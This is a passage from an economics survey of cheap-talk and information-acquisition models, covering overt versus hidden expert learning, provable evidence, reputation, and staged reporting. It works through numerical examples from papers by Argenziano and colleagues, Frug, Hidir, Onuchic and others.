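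The same reasoning can be applied to the table. Suppose the decision-maker has demanded six trials, and the expert openly runs one.

1. If she ignored him, his loss would be 0.0833 + 0.01 = 0.0933, and he would have done better to run none. So he must expect her to listen, and if she reasons this way she will. His loss is then 0.0656.
2. Now suppose he runs two. If she ignored him, his loss would be 0.1033. If they used only two messages for the three possible results, it would be 0.0721. Both are worse than the 0.0656 he could have had with one trial. So he must expect to report all three results, which gives him 0.0617.
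3. A third trial would raise his loss to 0.0633, so he stops at two.

The expert now runs two trials, the number she would have chosen herself, rather than putting in extra effort. The test also rules out milder threats. Without it, she could get a third trial without ever ignoring the expert. If they used only two messages after two trials, he would prefer three trials at 0.0633 to two at 0.0721. To get a fourth trial, she would have to ignore an expert who had run only one, because he prefers one honestly reported trial to four.

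Argenziano and colleagues show that if b is at most 1/(√(1 + 2/(3c)) + 1), which is 0.108 when c is 1/100, there is an equilibrium without threats in which the expert runs n* trials and reports the results in full. However many trials he runs, the players then use the most informative equilibrium available, and he chooses the number the decision maker would have chosen. Her decision is as precise as if she had run the trials herself, but her loss falls from 0.062 to 0.042 because he pays for them.

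This is the expert's favourite equilibrium. Every other Pareto-efficient equilibrium, meaning one that no other equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other, is worse for him and so better for the decision-maker. Since she bears none of the cost of learning, she can gain only from a more precise decision. Whether the expert learns more than she would have therefore depends on which efficient equilibrium they reach. If they reach the expert's favourite, as Lyu and Suen assume, he never does. Similarly, in the 2011 calculations by Argenziano and colleagues, advice in the expert's favourite equilibrium almost never led to a more precise decision than direct learning, though it often did equally well. In the decision-maker's favourite, advice led to a more precise decision over a large range of costs and biases.

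The courtroom example suggests that the threat might still hold if it rests on a rule set before the expert begins work. A judge who disqualifies a poorly prepared witness is applying such a rule. The witness can't expect to change it by running one trial, and the judge doesn't need to ask what the witness was thinking. A client who has only told her adviser that she expects thorough work is in a much weaker position, because once she has a thin but honest report, she would do better to use it.

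### When she cannot see how hard he worked

If the expert's effort is hidden, the decision-maker can't punish him for learning too little. He may still learn more than she would have, because her response to each message depends on how much she expects him to learn. If he secretly learns less, he has to choose among responses suited to a better-informed expert.

Suppose a trial costs 1/35. The first trial is worth 1/36 to a decision-maker who learns directly, so she would run none, and her loss would be 1/12. Now suppose she instead relies on a hidden expert and expects him to run one trial. She chooses 1/3 if he reports a failure and 2/3 if he reports a success. If he skips the trial, he would like her to choose 1/2 + b, but no message leads to that action. An expert with no bias would have to settle for 1/3 or 2/3, for a loss of 1/12 + (1/6)² = 1/9. Running the trial reduces his loss to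 1/18, so the trial is worth 1/18 to him, twice its value to a decision-maker who learns directly.

A biased expert loses less by skipping the trial, because he can say "success" and get an action of 2/3, which is closer to what he wants. The trial is therefore worth 1/18 − b/3 to him, which is at least 1/35 when b is at most 17/210, or about 0.081. He doesn't want a second trial either. It would be worth only b/9 to him, because he couldn't report a middling result if he got one success and one failure.

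In this equilibrium, the decision-maker's loss falls by a third, from 1/12 to 1/18, so the precision of her decision (one divided by the residual variance) rises by 50%.

If she could watch the expert, she would get no advice at this price. If she saw him run no trial, she would choose an action of 1/2 and he would lose 0.0833, which is less than the 0.0841 he would lose by running the trial and reporting it honestly. In their 2011 calculations, Argenziano and colleagues found that overt learning always served the decision-maker at least as well as covert learning, but they stopped at a price of 0.027, and direct learning stops being worthwhile soon above that. For an expert with almost no bias, covert learning can serve her better at any price between 1/36 and 1/18.

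Fixed replies can also lead the expert to run two trials when she would run only one. Suppose b is at most 1/24 and she expects two trials, so her replies are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. If the expert runs only one, his posterior mean is 1/3 or 2/3, and the closest replies are 1/4 and 3/4. Each misses his estimate by 1/12, which raises his loss from 1/18 to 1/16. A second trial lowers the loss to 1/24, so it is worth 1/48 to him, compared with 1/72 to someone who learns directly. If a trial costs between 1/72 and 1/48, the expert runs two and she would run one. Her loss with the expert is then 40% to 45% lower than her loss alone, counting the cost of the trial she would have run.

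The gain comes from the missing replies. In the one-trial case, an expert who knows nothing can't get the decision-maker to choose 1/2, the best action given no information. Szalay's *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (2005) studies a principal whose agent gathers information and then chooses the action himself. Even when the two agree completely about which action is best, the principal can gain by ruling out or penalizing intermediate actions, because a poorly informed agent would choose them. In the model of Argenziano and colleagues, the intermediate reply is missing because the decision-maker expects a better-informed expert, not because anyone has removed it.

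They give standardized ratings as an example of a fixed vocabulary. Equity analysts at Standard & Poor's use a five-point scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy", however much they know about a company. An analyst who has hardly looked at a company has to say "hold" or guess, but "hold" suits an uninformed analyst better than any reply in the one-trial example does.

The expert might try to escape by telling the decision-maker that he has done less work than she expected. Argenziano and colleagues prove that any outcome possible when she takes account of such remarks is also possible when she ignores them. That settles which outcomes can be equilibria, but not how plausible they are. As with the expensive studies in the last section, an expert who had run no trial when a trial costs 1/35 would want to say so. Forward induction can't settle the matter here because, as Bijkerk and colleagues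 point out, it applies only when others can see how much information the expert has bought.

### Why the extra effort appears only at some prices

Trials come in whole numbers, so a small change in price often leaves the number she would buy unchanged. At prices between 1/72 and 1/36, she buys exactly one. Near 1/36, that trial is barely worth its price to her, and a second is too expensive even for an expert who faces fixed replies. Near 1/72, a second trial is almost worth its price to her, and fixed replies are enough to make it worth buying.

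The table compares the two for an expert with almost no bias. The last column comes from checking whether he would gain by running any smaller number of trials when she expects the full number.

| Trial | Highest price she would pay for it | Highest price at which a hidden expert still runs it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1/36 | 1/18 |
| Second | 1/72 | 1/48 |
| Third | 1/120 | 1/75 |
| Fourth | 1/180 | 1/120 |

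At any price between the two figures in a row, the expert runs one more trial than she would. No row covers prices between 1/48 and 1/36, where both run one trial, or the much narrower gap between 1/75 and 1/72, where both run two. The ranges for the third and fourth trials meet at 1/120.

Argenziano and colleagues prove that such ranges exist for every number of trials, provided b is at most 1/(4(n + 3)), where n is the number she would buy. Their formula guarantees somewhat narrower ranges than those in the table, with upper ends of 1/90 for the third trial and 1/144 for the fourth, and they say that their conditions are stronger than necessary. A larger bias shrinks the ranges, because an upward-biased expert who skips a trial can give the higher reply when in doubt. For the third trial, the upper end of the range is 1/75 − b/15, so at a price of 1/100 the hidden expert runs three trials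 if b is below 1/20. Her loss is then 1/30, compared with 1/24 for direct learning and 1/48 for an overt expert whom she can hold to six trials.

As in the overt case, the expert has a favourite equilibrium in which he runs n* trials and reports them all. It exists if b is at most 1/(2√(1 + 2/(3c)) + 2), which is 0.054 when c is 1/100. This limit is exactly half the one for overt learning. It is stricter because the expert can secretly run a different number of trials, so that his results fall between her replies, and a biased expert can use the gaps to push her reply upward. When b is within the limit, the error from replies that don't fit his results outweighs what he gains from the push.

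### How small the bias has to be

The expert's bias is not an advantage in this model. An unbiased expert would run just as many extra trials, and bias only limits how much the expert can report. Argenziano and colleagues contrast this with a model by Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik, in which the expert can prove what he finds and an initial difference of opinion makes him work harder.

The bias also has to be smaller when learning costs less. The condition for an overt expert to outperform direct learning allows a bias of up to 0.089 when the price is 1/100, 0.035 when it is 1/1,000, and 0.012 when it is 1/10,000. When trials cost little, a decision-maker buys many of them, and an expert with many possible results is tempted to exaggerate unless his bias is tiny.

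For example, if b is 1/20 and a trial costs 1/10,000, the decision maker would run 39 trials herself. The residual variance would be 0.0041, and her total loss, including the cost of the trials, would be 0.0080. If the expert ran the same 39 trials, he could credibly report only which of three groups his result fell into, and her loss would be 0.0185. Even if the expert knew θ exactly, her loss would be 0.0159, about twice what it would be if she did the work herself. The model's favorable results about advice therefore apply to questions that are expensive to investigate. Argenziano and colleagues observe that there may not be much information to lose on such questions.

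### Whether it depends on trials

Argenziano and colleagues expect the overt result to hold for other ways of learning, since the decision-maker can always threaten to ignore the expert. They are more cautious about hidden learning, where an expert who secretly learned less would have to lose more from the decision-maker's fixed replies than he saved in effort. The expert would also have to pass on enough of what he learned. The paper leaves open which kinds of learning meet these conditions.

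In the last section's example, every unit of variance removed cost the same, however much the expert already knew. A decision-maker learning directly at that cost would acquire no information if it cost more than it was worth, and would refine the study without limit if it cost less. Threatening to ignore the expert can't improve on that. When information costs more than it is worth, the expert would rather be ignored than acquire any, and when it costs less, the decision-maker would already want to know everything. The threat helps only if returns diminish, because then the early trials leave the expert a surplus that the decision-maker can make him spend on later ones.

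In that example, Pei's expert overspent when the decision-maker's replies were fixed, but only if information cost more than it was worth. A small error in what she expected would then grow until he stopped studying. His choice is more robust when he can run only whole trials. At a price of 1/35, the expert with no bias loses 0.084 if he runs one trial, 0.111 if he runs none and 0.113 if he runs two, so a small mistake in her replies would not change his choice.

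An expert who learns through trials can also put effort into getting results that he never reports, which an expert with Pei's choice of studies would avoid. The November 2011 version of the paper by Argenziano and colleagues explains why this waste is usually limited. An expert has little reason to put effort into getting a result if he expects much of it to be lost in transmission, so he tends to stop at a number of trials that he can report in full or almost in full.

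### Who pays

Most of the decision-maker's gain comes from not paying for the research. Argenziano and colleagues calculate what she gains when an expert runs one more trial than she would have. The added precision alone is worth from a few per cent, when trials are cheap, to about 25%, when they are expensive. Including what she saves on trials, the gain is between 40% and 52%. When each trial costs 1/100, an expert who runs three trials lowers her total loss from 0.062 to 0.033. About 0.020 of this reduction is the cost of the two trials she no longer buys, and only 0.008 comes from the third trial.

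The expert would rather not be consulted. If he could refuse and the decision-maker then did her own research, she would run two trials, and his loss would be 0.042 plus b². In his favourite equilibrium as an adviser, his loss is 0.062 plus b², because he has to run the two trials himself. He cannot refuse in the model, but in practice an adviser would want a fee, which would reduce the decision-maker's saving.

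There is still a surplus to pay the fee, because an extra trial benefits both of them. At a cost of 1/100 per trial, their combined loss, leaving out b², is 0.103 if she runs two trials herself, 0.096 if the expert runs four, and 0.102 if he runs six. Six trials are good for her but wasteful for the pair, because the last two cost more than both players together gain from them. Argenziano and colleagues prove that, under the conditions for extra effort, two partners who divide the work have a higher combined payoff in at least one equilibrium than if one of them did it all, and the surplus is enough to compensate the partner who does the research. A later section compares this with letting the expert decide.

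They leave open what would happen if the decision-maker subsidized the trials. The numbers at 1/100 give a partial answer for the case where she can see the expert's work. To make him prefer four trials to his favourite two, she would have to pay him a bonus of 0.0061, the difference between his losses in the table. Her own loss, including the bonus, would be 0.034, compared with 0.042 if he ran two trials without a bonus. She would do better by threatening to ignore him unless he runs six trials, which would reduce her loss to 0.021. But the bonus doesn't require her to disregard honest advice, and it leaves the expert no worse off than in the equilibrium he likes best.

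## When it is unclear whether the expert knows anything

In the last section, the decision-maker could not always observe how many trials the expert ran, but in equilibrium she knew the number. Often she is less certain how much the expert has learned. In an earlier example, a reporter checked only two thirds of his tips, and his editor could not tell which ones. This uncertainty changes how a decision-maker interprets an expert's silence, what the expert can gain by learning, and whether he will admit that he has learned something.

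### Proving that one has looked

In David Austen-Smith's *Strategic Transmission of Costly Information* (1994), as Argenziano and colleagues describe it, the expert either acquires complete information or stays ignorant. How much he can achieve depends on what he can prove, and the uniform case with squared losses shows why.

Suppose first that the expert can prove nothing, so the decision maker knows only the probability p that he has learned θ. A fully informed expert can only babble if his bias b is 1/4 or more, and doubt about his knowledge does not change this limit. With such a bias, an ignorant expert wants an action of 1/2 + b, which is at least 3/4. If he ever sent the message for the lower of two actions, that action would be at most 1/2, and he would prefer it only if the higher one were at least 1. So he always asks for the higher action. The possibility that the expert is ignorant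 therefore pulls the higher action down towards 1/2, which makes it more attractive to an informed expert who has seen a low state.

Suppose an expert who has studied can prove that he has, for instance by showing the data he bought, but can't prove what he learned from them. An ignorant expert can't prove his ignorance. The decision-maker takes one action when she sees proof and a lower one when she doesn't. An expert who has seen a high θ shows his proof, and one who has seen a low θ pretends to know nothing.

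For example, suppose b is 0.3 and five experts in eight are able to study, while the other three can't get the data. There is an equilibrium in which the decision maker chooses 0.6 after seeing proof and 0.4 otherwise. An informed expert is indifferent between these actions when his ideal, θ + 0.3, is 0.5, so he shows proof if θ is above 0.2. When he shows proof, θ is therefore between 0.2 and 1, with a mean of 0.6. The experts without proof are the uninformed three eighths, for whom θ has a mean of 0.5, and the informed one eighth with θ below 0.2, for whom the mean is 0.1. The mean for the two groups together is 0.4, so both of her actions are optimal.

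This works for any bias b below 1/2, twice the usual limit, as long as some experts can study and some can't. Informed experts show proof when θ is above a cut point t. If t were 0, the decision-maker would choose 1/2 with or without proof, and if the two actions differed even slightly, informed experts with θ below 1/2 − b would prefer the lower one. If t were close to 1, she would choose about 1/2 without proof and about 1 with it, and many informed experts with θ below t would show proof. At some cut point in between, no informed expert wants to switch.

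The decision maker learns nothing from what the expert says alongside the proof, because at this bias every informed expert would describe the state as high. She learns only from his choice to show that he had looked, which lowers the residual variance from 0.083 to just 0.073. Changing the share of experts who are able to study can't lower it much further. If almost all of them can, she takes silence as such strong evidence of a low state that almost everyone shows proof, and seeing proof then tells her almost nothing.

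Learning is nevertheless worth a great deal to the expert. If she chooses a₀ without proof and a₁ with it, learning is worth (a₁ − a₀)(1 − t)² to him, which is 0.128 in the example. A person deciding alone would gain at most 1/12, or 0.083, from knowing θ exactly. Learning is worth more to the expert because, without proof, she may take him for someone hiding a low state. If studying costs 0.1, every expert who can study does, and his expected loss including the cost is 0.215. If she ignored all experts, he would not study and would lose only 0.173.

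### Ignorant experts with an agenda

An ignorant expert may also not care about the state at all. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) model such an expert in *Bayesian Bullshit*. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who held that someone indifferent to the truth harms it more than a liar does. With probability p, their expert knows θ and has the usual upward bias. Otherwise he is ignorant and wants either the highest or the lowest action he can get. In this case he has no reason to learn the state, since he would send the same message whatever he found.

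The possibility that the expert is uninformed makes both the decision-maker and an informed expert worse off if the uninformed expert wants high actions, but it can make both better off if he wants low actions. For example, an expert who is certainly informed and has an upward bias of 1/5 can credibly say only whether θ is in the bottom tenth of its range, which leaves a residual variance of 0.061. Suppose instead that one expert in ten is uninformed and always says "low". The decision-maker then discounts "low" reports and responds to them with a higher action. This makes "low" more acceptable to an informed expert, who now uses it whenever θ is below 0.23. The two messages divide the states more evenly, and the residual variance falls to 0.054, even though a tenth of the advice is noise. If the uninformed experts always said "high", the residual variance would rise to 0.064.

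The benefit disappears once about 28% of experts are ignorant. Srivastava and colleagues also find that when the ignorant expert is equally likely to want high or low actions, the decision maker can still gain if ignorant experts are rare enough. Their formula for the cut point gives exactly 0.2 for the numbers in the previous example, because an expert who can't prove that he has studied must accept the low action that their ignorant expert chooses freely. Proof helps by forcing ignorant experts into the lower group when they would rather be in the higher one.

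### Learning as a sign of good faith

In Hidir (2017), *Information Acquisition and Credibility in Cheap Talk*, unlike in the models so far, only the expert knows his bias and whether he is already informed. He can also pay to learn. Learning has an intrinsic value, because it tells him something, and a signaling value, because paying for it can make him more credible.

An example with invented payoffs separates the two. A firm chooses how much to invest, y, in a product that is equally likely to fail (θ = 0) or succeed (θ = 1). Its loss is (y − θ)². Its adviser is equally likely to be honest, with the same loss as the firm, or a promoter, who gains 0.3y whether or not the product succeeds. Either type can pay c for a study that reveals θ. The firm sees whether the adviser ran the study but not what it found.

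If only honest advisers run the study, the firm believes any adviser who has run it and invests 0 or 1 as he advises. If there was no study, the firm invests 1/2. Before subtracting the study's cost c, an honest adviser gains 0.25 from running it. A promoter could also run it, ignore the result and announce success, which would raise investment from 1/2 to 1 and gain him 0.15. So when c is between 0.15 and 0.25, honest advisers run the study and promoters don't.

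| Cost of the study | Who runs it | Firm's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | Both | 0.167 |
| 0.10 | The honest adviser, and the promoter a quarter of the time | 0.146 |
| 0.15 to 0.25 | The honest adviser only | 0.125 |
| Above 0.25 | Nobody | 0.250 |

The promoter values the study only as a signal, and so does an honest adviser who already knows that the product will succeed. If the honest adviser skipped the study, the firm would take him for a promoter, so he would pay up to 0.25 for it.

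The table illustrates results that Hidir proves for a richer model. An equilibrium that separates the two kinds of expert is the most informative and the best for welfare, and advice from an initially uninformed expert is most precise at an intermediate cost. Welfare can rise with the cost. As the cost of the study, c, rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the promoter's net gain stays the same, while the combined expected losses of the firm and the honest adviser fall from 0.219 to 0.200.

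If the firm can't see whether the promoter ran the study, the study can't serve as a signal. He skips it and announces success anyway, and the firm's loss is 0.167 at any cost low enough that an honest adviser still studies. When the cost c is 0.04, hiding the study is an improvement, because the advice is as precise as before and the promoter no longer pays for research he will ignore. When c is 0.16, the firm would rather see whether he ran it. Hidir finds the same trade-off, in which covert learning is less wasteful but makes communication less precise.

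Here the decision-maker uses the expert's visible effort to judge what he wants, rather than how much he knows as in the last section. A study that takes little effort doesn't help her do this, however much it reveals. Telling the honest adviser from the promoter also requires that the honest adviser value the study more than the promoter does, and the example would no longer work if the promoter gained 0.6y instead of 0.3y.

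### Reputation

An adviser who will be consulted again has another reason to be careful, because he has a reputation to maintain. According to Arieli and Stewart, work by Best and Quigley and by Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti shows that such a reputation may let an expert who can prove nothing get his commitment payoff, at least approximately and under some conditions.

Reputation can also make an expert avoid being tested. *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) studies an expert who advises one client after another. No one, including the expert, knows whether he is very good or less good at assessing projects. A favorable assessment gives him a certificate, which he can release or withhold, and a project can go ahead only if he releases one. The client then decides how much effort to put in. The project succeeds only if it is good and the client's effort pays off, and everyone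 sees the outcome. The expert cares about his clients' returns, but his wage depends on his reputation, and he dislikes risk to it.

Suppose a very good expert is right 90% of the time and a less good one 60%, and clients think the two equally likely. Starting a project costs the client 0.2, and success is worth 1. The client's effort e is the probability that a good project succeeds. The client chooses e = 0.6 if effort costs 0.625e², and e = 0.75 if it costs only 0.5e².

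| | Costlier effort | Cheaper effort |
|---|---|---|
| Client's effort | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Client's expected surplus | 0.025 | 0.081 |
| Chance he is very good, after a success | 60% | 60% |
| Chance he is very good, after a failure | 42% | 37% |

Making effort easier for the client more than triples the client's expected surplus, but it also makes failure harder to blame on the client. An expert who worries enough about his reputation falling to 37% will withhold every certificate. Silence leaves his reputation unchanged, so he faces the same choice next time and withholds again. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that for some levels of risk aversion and career concern, an expert stays silent forever when effort is easy but gives advice when it is harder. In those cases, clients gain nothing from the easier effort.

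They claim only that this can happen, and their proof may need an expert who is very averse to risk. The result also depends on the client changing their effort in response. If effort stayed the same, making it easier could never stop advice that the expert would otherwise have given. A lower cost of starting a project can't stop such advice either, because it doesn't change what a failure implies. Silence need not last forever if the public sometimes sees how the expert's routine work turned out. But if the public sees this only once every 100 periods on average, an expert who at first strictly prefers silence will take at least 100 periods on average to support a project.

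The client exerts the effort here, not the expert, so the model doesn't show that easier research produces worse advice. The expert also can't forge a certificate, which removes much of what makes cheap talk difficult. Lukyanov and Vlasova don't consider an expert who could recommend a project after a bad assessment, and who would therefore have other ways to manage his reputation.

### When disagreement encourages learning

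An expert who can prove his findings but may withhold them has different reasons to learn. In Che and Kartik's model from the last section, the expert and the decision-maker want the same thing, but the expert works harder to learn the more their initial beliefs differ. The decision-maker therefore prefers an expert whose initial beliefs differ from hers, even though he will sometimes hide what he finds.

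*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) helps to explain the expert's enthusiasm. Roughly, when two people start with different beliefs, each expects better evidence to bring the other's belief closer to their own. Suppose the expert thinks a drug is 80% likely to work, and the decision-maker thinks 40%. A test that is right 80% of the time would move her to 73% if positive and to 14% if negative. She expects to end up at 40% on average. He thinks a positive result is more likely than she does, so he expects her to end up at 54% on average, or 65% if the test is right 90% of the time. If he shared her initial belief, he would not expect the test to move her on average.

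If the expert can't prove the result, disagreement may not encourage learning. Suppose her action equals her belief, and he wants it to equal his. After a negative result from the 80% test, he puts the drug's chances at 50%. She would put them at 14% if he told the truth and 73% if he lied. Since 73% is closer to 50%, he lies, so she can't rely on anything he says about that test. After a negative result from the 90% test, he puts the chances at 31%. She would put them at 7% if he told the truth and 86% if he lied, so he tells the truth. When nothing can be proved, disagreement can encourage learning only if the evidence is strong enough to settle most of the disagreement.

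Disagreement about aims can also encourage learning, even if the decision-maker doesn't know what the expert's aims are. In *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (Onuchic 2022), a seller can prove what he knows about a product or keep quiet, and only he knows how profitable the sale would be. Suppose a sale earns him 3 on half of his products and loses him 1 on the others. Each product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the buyer's chance of buying it equals how likely she thinks it is to be good. If he learns nothing, she buys each product with probability one half, and he averages 0.5 per product.

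If the expert studies the products, he proves it when a profitable product is good or an unprofitable one is bad, and otherwise says nothing. When he is silent, the product is either profitable and bad or unprofitable and good, so the buyer still puts the chance that it is good at 1/2. She now buys the profitable products 75% of the time and the others 25%, and his average payoff is 1. He will study if it costs less than 0.5.

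Now suppose the seller must reveal his margins. The buyer takes his silence about a profitable product to mean that it is bad, and his silence about an unprofitable one to mean that it is good. She would learn everything he knew, but she would again buy each kind half the time on average. Studying would gain him nothing, so he stops, and she learns nothing. Onuchic shows more generally that transparency about the seller's motives reduces the precision of what he learns. This too depends on his being able to prove what he finds. If he could only talk, he would call every profitable product good and every unprofitable one bad, and a buyer who could not tell which products were profitable would ignore him.

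### Cheap evidence and free evidence

Onuchic's seller has a reason to learn because his margins differ across products. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, consider an expert who wants the highest action possible, like the manager of an asset who wants the market to value it highly. He can learn whatever he likes about θ, though finer information costs him more, and he can pay a fee to have a finding certified. His claims are not credible without a certificate.

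In the uniform case with a fee of 0.1 and free, hidden learning, the decision-maker chooses 0.1 if the expert shows no certificate, so he gains by certifying any finding above 0.2. The average state below 0.2 is 0.1, so her response is right. In the best case for her, he learns θ exactly and certifies every value above 0.2, which leaves a residual variance of only 0.0007. But an expert who cares only about the action does equally well if he learns only whether θ is above 0.2, because her action after a certificate averages 0.6 either way.

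If learning costs anything, the expert is no longer indifferent. Two certified findings of 0.5 and 0.7 give him the same expected payoff as a single finding of 0.6, which costs less to learn. Two findings that he would not certify lead to the same action, so he merges those too. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that he never acquires more than two findings, one certified and one not. As the cost of learning shrinks towards zero, every equilibrium approaches the one in which he learns only whether θ is above 0.2. The residual variance is then 0.043, 65 times what it could be if learning were free.

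Pei's expert merges findings for a similar reason, but only if they lead to the same message. An expert with squared losses and a bias of b would not merge 0.5 and 0.7, because he cares whether the action fits the state. The information here is extremely coarse because the expert does not care about that fit. In pure cheap talk, he would learn nothing at any positive cost, so the decision-maker gets even this yes-or-no answer only because of the certificate.

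He also learns only because she can't watch him. Whatever he learns, her actions average 1/2, so a study can't raise his expected payoff and he would rather be seen not to run one. If she couldn't see whether he had run one but believed he was ignorant, his silence would earn him 1/2, and he would be tempted to study in secret and certify good news. She therefore always does at least as well when his learning is hidden as when she can see it. A small certification fee also helps her. If certification were free, he would learn nothing and certify that, and she would treat any failure to do so as a sign that he was hiding something.

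### When the expert may have had no chance to learn

Arieli and Stewart's result that an expert who can prove his findings does not need commitment assumes that he can always run at least one test. If he might have been unable to run any, his silence is ambiguous. Whether this matters depends on what the best investigation would have told the decision maker.

The prosecutor's commitment payoff was a 60% conviction rate. Reaching it required convicting every guilty defendant, so an acquittal proved innocence. If one investigation in ten doesn't take place, some acquitted defendants will be guilty, and the judge can convict at most 54%. Any chance that the prosecutor was unable to run a test, however small, lowers the highest conviction rate he can achieve.

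An expert whose bad news was never conclusive can do better. The mayor from an earlier section cancels a programme if its chance of success is below 1/3, launches it above 2/3 and runs a pilot in between. Suppose she puts the chance at 1/2, and her adviser earns 2 from a pilot, 3 from a launch and nothing from a cancellation. If he could commit to reporting honestly, he would choose a study that moved her estimate to 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability, and he would earn 2.5 on average.

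He can get the same payoff even if he is unable to run a study a third of the time. When he can run one, he chooses a study that leaves her belief at 2/3 three quarters of the time and otherwise proves that the programme will fail. He shows the good result and keeps quiet about the bad one. He has no study in a third of all cases and hides a bad result in another sixth, so her belief after silence is 1/3, just enough for a pilot. She runs the pilot even when he is hiding bad news because she can't tell whether he has a study. If he could talk but not show results, he would always claim the good result, she would ignore him and run a pilot, and he would get 2.

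The expert in this example wants the same thing in every state. For an expert whose preferences depend on the state, Arieli and Stewart let him use one of his tests to learn the state and the rest to repeat a less revealing test. He shows one result from the repeated test, and uses his knowledge of the state only to choose which one. The decision-maker allows for this, and her beliefs end up as they would under full commitment. An expert without proof could also use the state to choose what to say, but the decision-maker would see no test result that limited what he could claim.

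## Learning and reporting in stages

So far, every expert finished learning before he spoke. An expert who knew only which of ten intervals contained θ gave excellent advice, provided he couldn't secretly learn more. If he has to report while he is still learning, what he learns later does less harm, because his earlier reports have already ruled out most of the claims he would like to make.

### Reporting each finding as it arrives

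In the simplest case, the expert does not control what he learns. *On Strategic Transmission of Gradually Arriving Information* (Frug, 2019) models an expert who learns in each period whether θ is above or below some point in the range of values still possible, and reports immediately. The decision-maker waits to act until the reports stop being useful.

Suppose again that the state is uniform and losses are squared. Both players know that θ is between 0 and z, and the next finding will show whether it is above x. If the decision-maker believes the report, "low" leads to the action x/2 and "high" to (x + z)/2. These actions are z/2 apart whatever x is. The report is credible only if they are at least 2b apart, so a single report is honest if z is at least 4b. If z is smaller, the expert babbles.

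When b = 1/100 and each finding halves the range, the expert honestly reports five findings, which place θ in one of 32 equal intervals. An expert who knew θ from the start could credibly distinguish only seven intervals, leaving a residual variance about forty times higher. The expert who reports in stages also ends up knowing θ almost exactly, but by then he can no longer influence the action.

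Adding a report can make an expert lie when he would otherwise have been honest. Suppose b = 1/6, the first finding shows whether θ is above 1/3, and, if it is, a second shows whether it is above 5/9. Honest reports lead to the actions 1/6, 4/9 and 7/9. An expert who learns that θ is below 1/3 wants an action of 1/3 on average. Telling the truth leads to 1/6, but saying "above 1/3" and then "below 5/9" leads to 4/9, which is closer to what he wants. Without the second report, the lie would have led to 2/3, so he would have been honest. Frug proves that this problem does not arise if the cutoff in every finding leaves at least 38.2% of the remaining range below it.

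### A doctor with two tests

An expert may also choose what to learn without the decision-maker watching. Frug (2015), in *Strategic Gradual Learning and Information Transmission*, returns to the doctor who wants his patient to spend one unit more than is best for her, but only if she is ill. As before, she is equally likely to be healthy (0), mildly ill (1) or severely ill (2), and a single report from a fully informed doctor leaves her with an expected squared error of 1/6.

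Now suppose the doctor starts out knowing no more than the patient. He has two free tests, one showing whether she has the mild illness and the other whether she has the severe one. Each takes a day, and he can run only one at a time. She knows which tests exist, but not which he runs or what they show. She can wait until he has had time for both. He makes one report, on whichever day he likes.

In one equilibrium, she learns her condition exactly:

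1. On day 1 he tests for the severe illness. If the result is positive, he reports immediately and she spends 2.
2. If it is negative, he keeps quiet and tests for the mild illness on day 2. She spends 1 if he then reports an illness and 0 if he doesn't.

She treats any report on day 1 as a diagnosis of severe illness, whatever words he uses. The table shows how the doctor does if he follows this plan or departs from it.

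| The doctor's plan | Her spending if healthy, mildly ill, severely ill | His expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Severe test first, honest reports | 0, 1, 2 | 0.67 |
| Mild test first, calling a mild illness severe | 0, 2, 1 | 1.33 |
| Severe test first, reporting "severe" whatever it shows | 2, 2, 2 | 1.67 |
| Both tests before any report | 0, 1, 1 | 1.67 |

To exaggerate a mild illness safely, the doctor has to know on day 1 that it is mild, and finding that out takes the whole day. If the patient is severely ill instead, he finds out on day 2, when he can get her to spend at most 1. If he tests for the severe illness first and gets a negative result, claiming that she is severely ill is as risky as it was for the doctor with only one test, because she may be healthy. He also has less reason to try it, since he loses 0.5 instead of 1.25 by waiting a day and telling the truth.

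Both players gain. Her error falls from 1/6 to zero, and his expected loss falls from 0.83 with a single final report to 0.67. The doctor reports early because she will believe a severe diagnosis only on day 1, not because anything outside the game makes him hurry. Frug calls this "strategic pressure". In the published version, *Strategic gradual learning and information transmission*, Frug (2018) states more generally that the timing of advice can reveal both how much the expert knows and what kind of information he has.

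The equilibrium depends on how likely each state of health is. If the severe illness is less than a third as likely as the mild one, the doctor tests for the mild one first and exaggerates it. If good health is less than a quarter as likely as mild illness, he reports "severe" on day 1 without much fear of overtreating a healthy patient.

### Longer lists of states

Frug extends the example to any number of illnesses, with a test for each but no test for health. For the patient to learn everything, the doctor must start with the most serious illness and work down, running one test per period without a break. If he had even one spare period, he could finish every test while she would still believe a diagnosis of the second-mildest illness, and he would give her that diagnosis when she had the mildest.

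The full schedule is sure to work if the doctor's gain from moving to a higher action, weighted by the probability of the state, is always larger in more serious states. In the example with two illnesses, comparing spending of 1 and 2 in this way shows why the severe illness must be at least a third as likely as the mild one. In the general model, Frug also assumes an infinite loss from treating a healthy patient or failing to treat an ill one, though he notes that a much smaller loss would be enough.

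Many problems have no counterpart to the healthy patient. Suppose θ is a whole number from 1 to n, with each equally likely, the usual squared losses and a whole-number bias b. The expert again tests the numbers from the top down. Full revelation is now impossible, because when only 1 and 2 remain, the expert would say "2" in either case. But high in the range, the possibility that θ is low deters him from lying, as the possibility of a healthy patient did. If he has found nothing so far and claims that θ is 40, the decision will be much higher than he wants if θ is really 5.

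Frug proves that the decision-maker can learn every state from 10b upwards. If the expert reports none of these states, the decision-maker knows only that θ is below 10b, and chooses 5b. With n = 50 and b = 2, she learns every number from 20 to 50. An expert who knew θ from the start could report only whether it was in 1–3, 4–12, 13–28 or 29–50. The residual variance is 11.4 with staged reports and 25.75 with a single report. The cutoff of 10b does not rise with n, so the poorly reported part of the range is a smaller share of a longer list.

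A better equilibrium than this one exists. In an early version of the paper, which allows only whole-number actions, Frug shows that with b = 1 the decision-maker can tell all the states apart except 2 and 3.

### Why the available tests matter

The doctor's honesty depends on his not having certain tests. Suppose he also had a test that showed whether the patient was healthy. He would run it on day 1 and report "severe" whenever she was ill. If she followed the original schedule, his expected loss would be 0.33, half his loss from being honest. Frug shows that adding any one of many other tests would also make full revelation impossible. A test does this if one of its results rules out health and the two mildest illnesses still possible are next to each other on the list.

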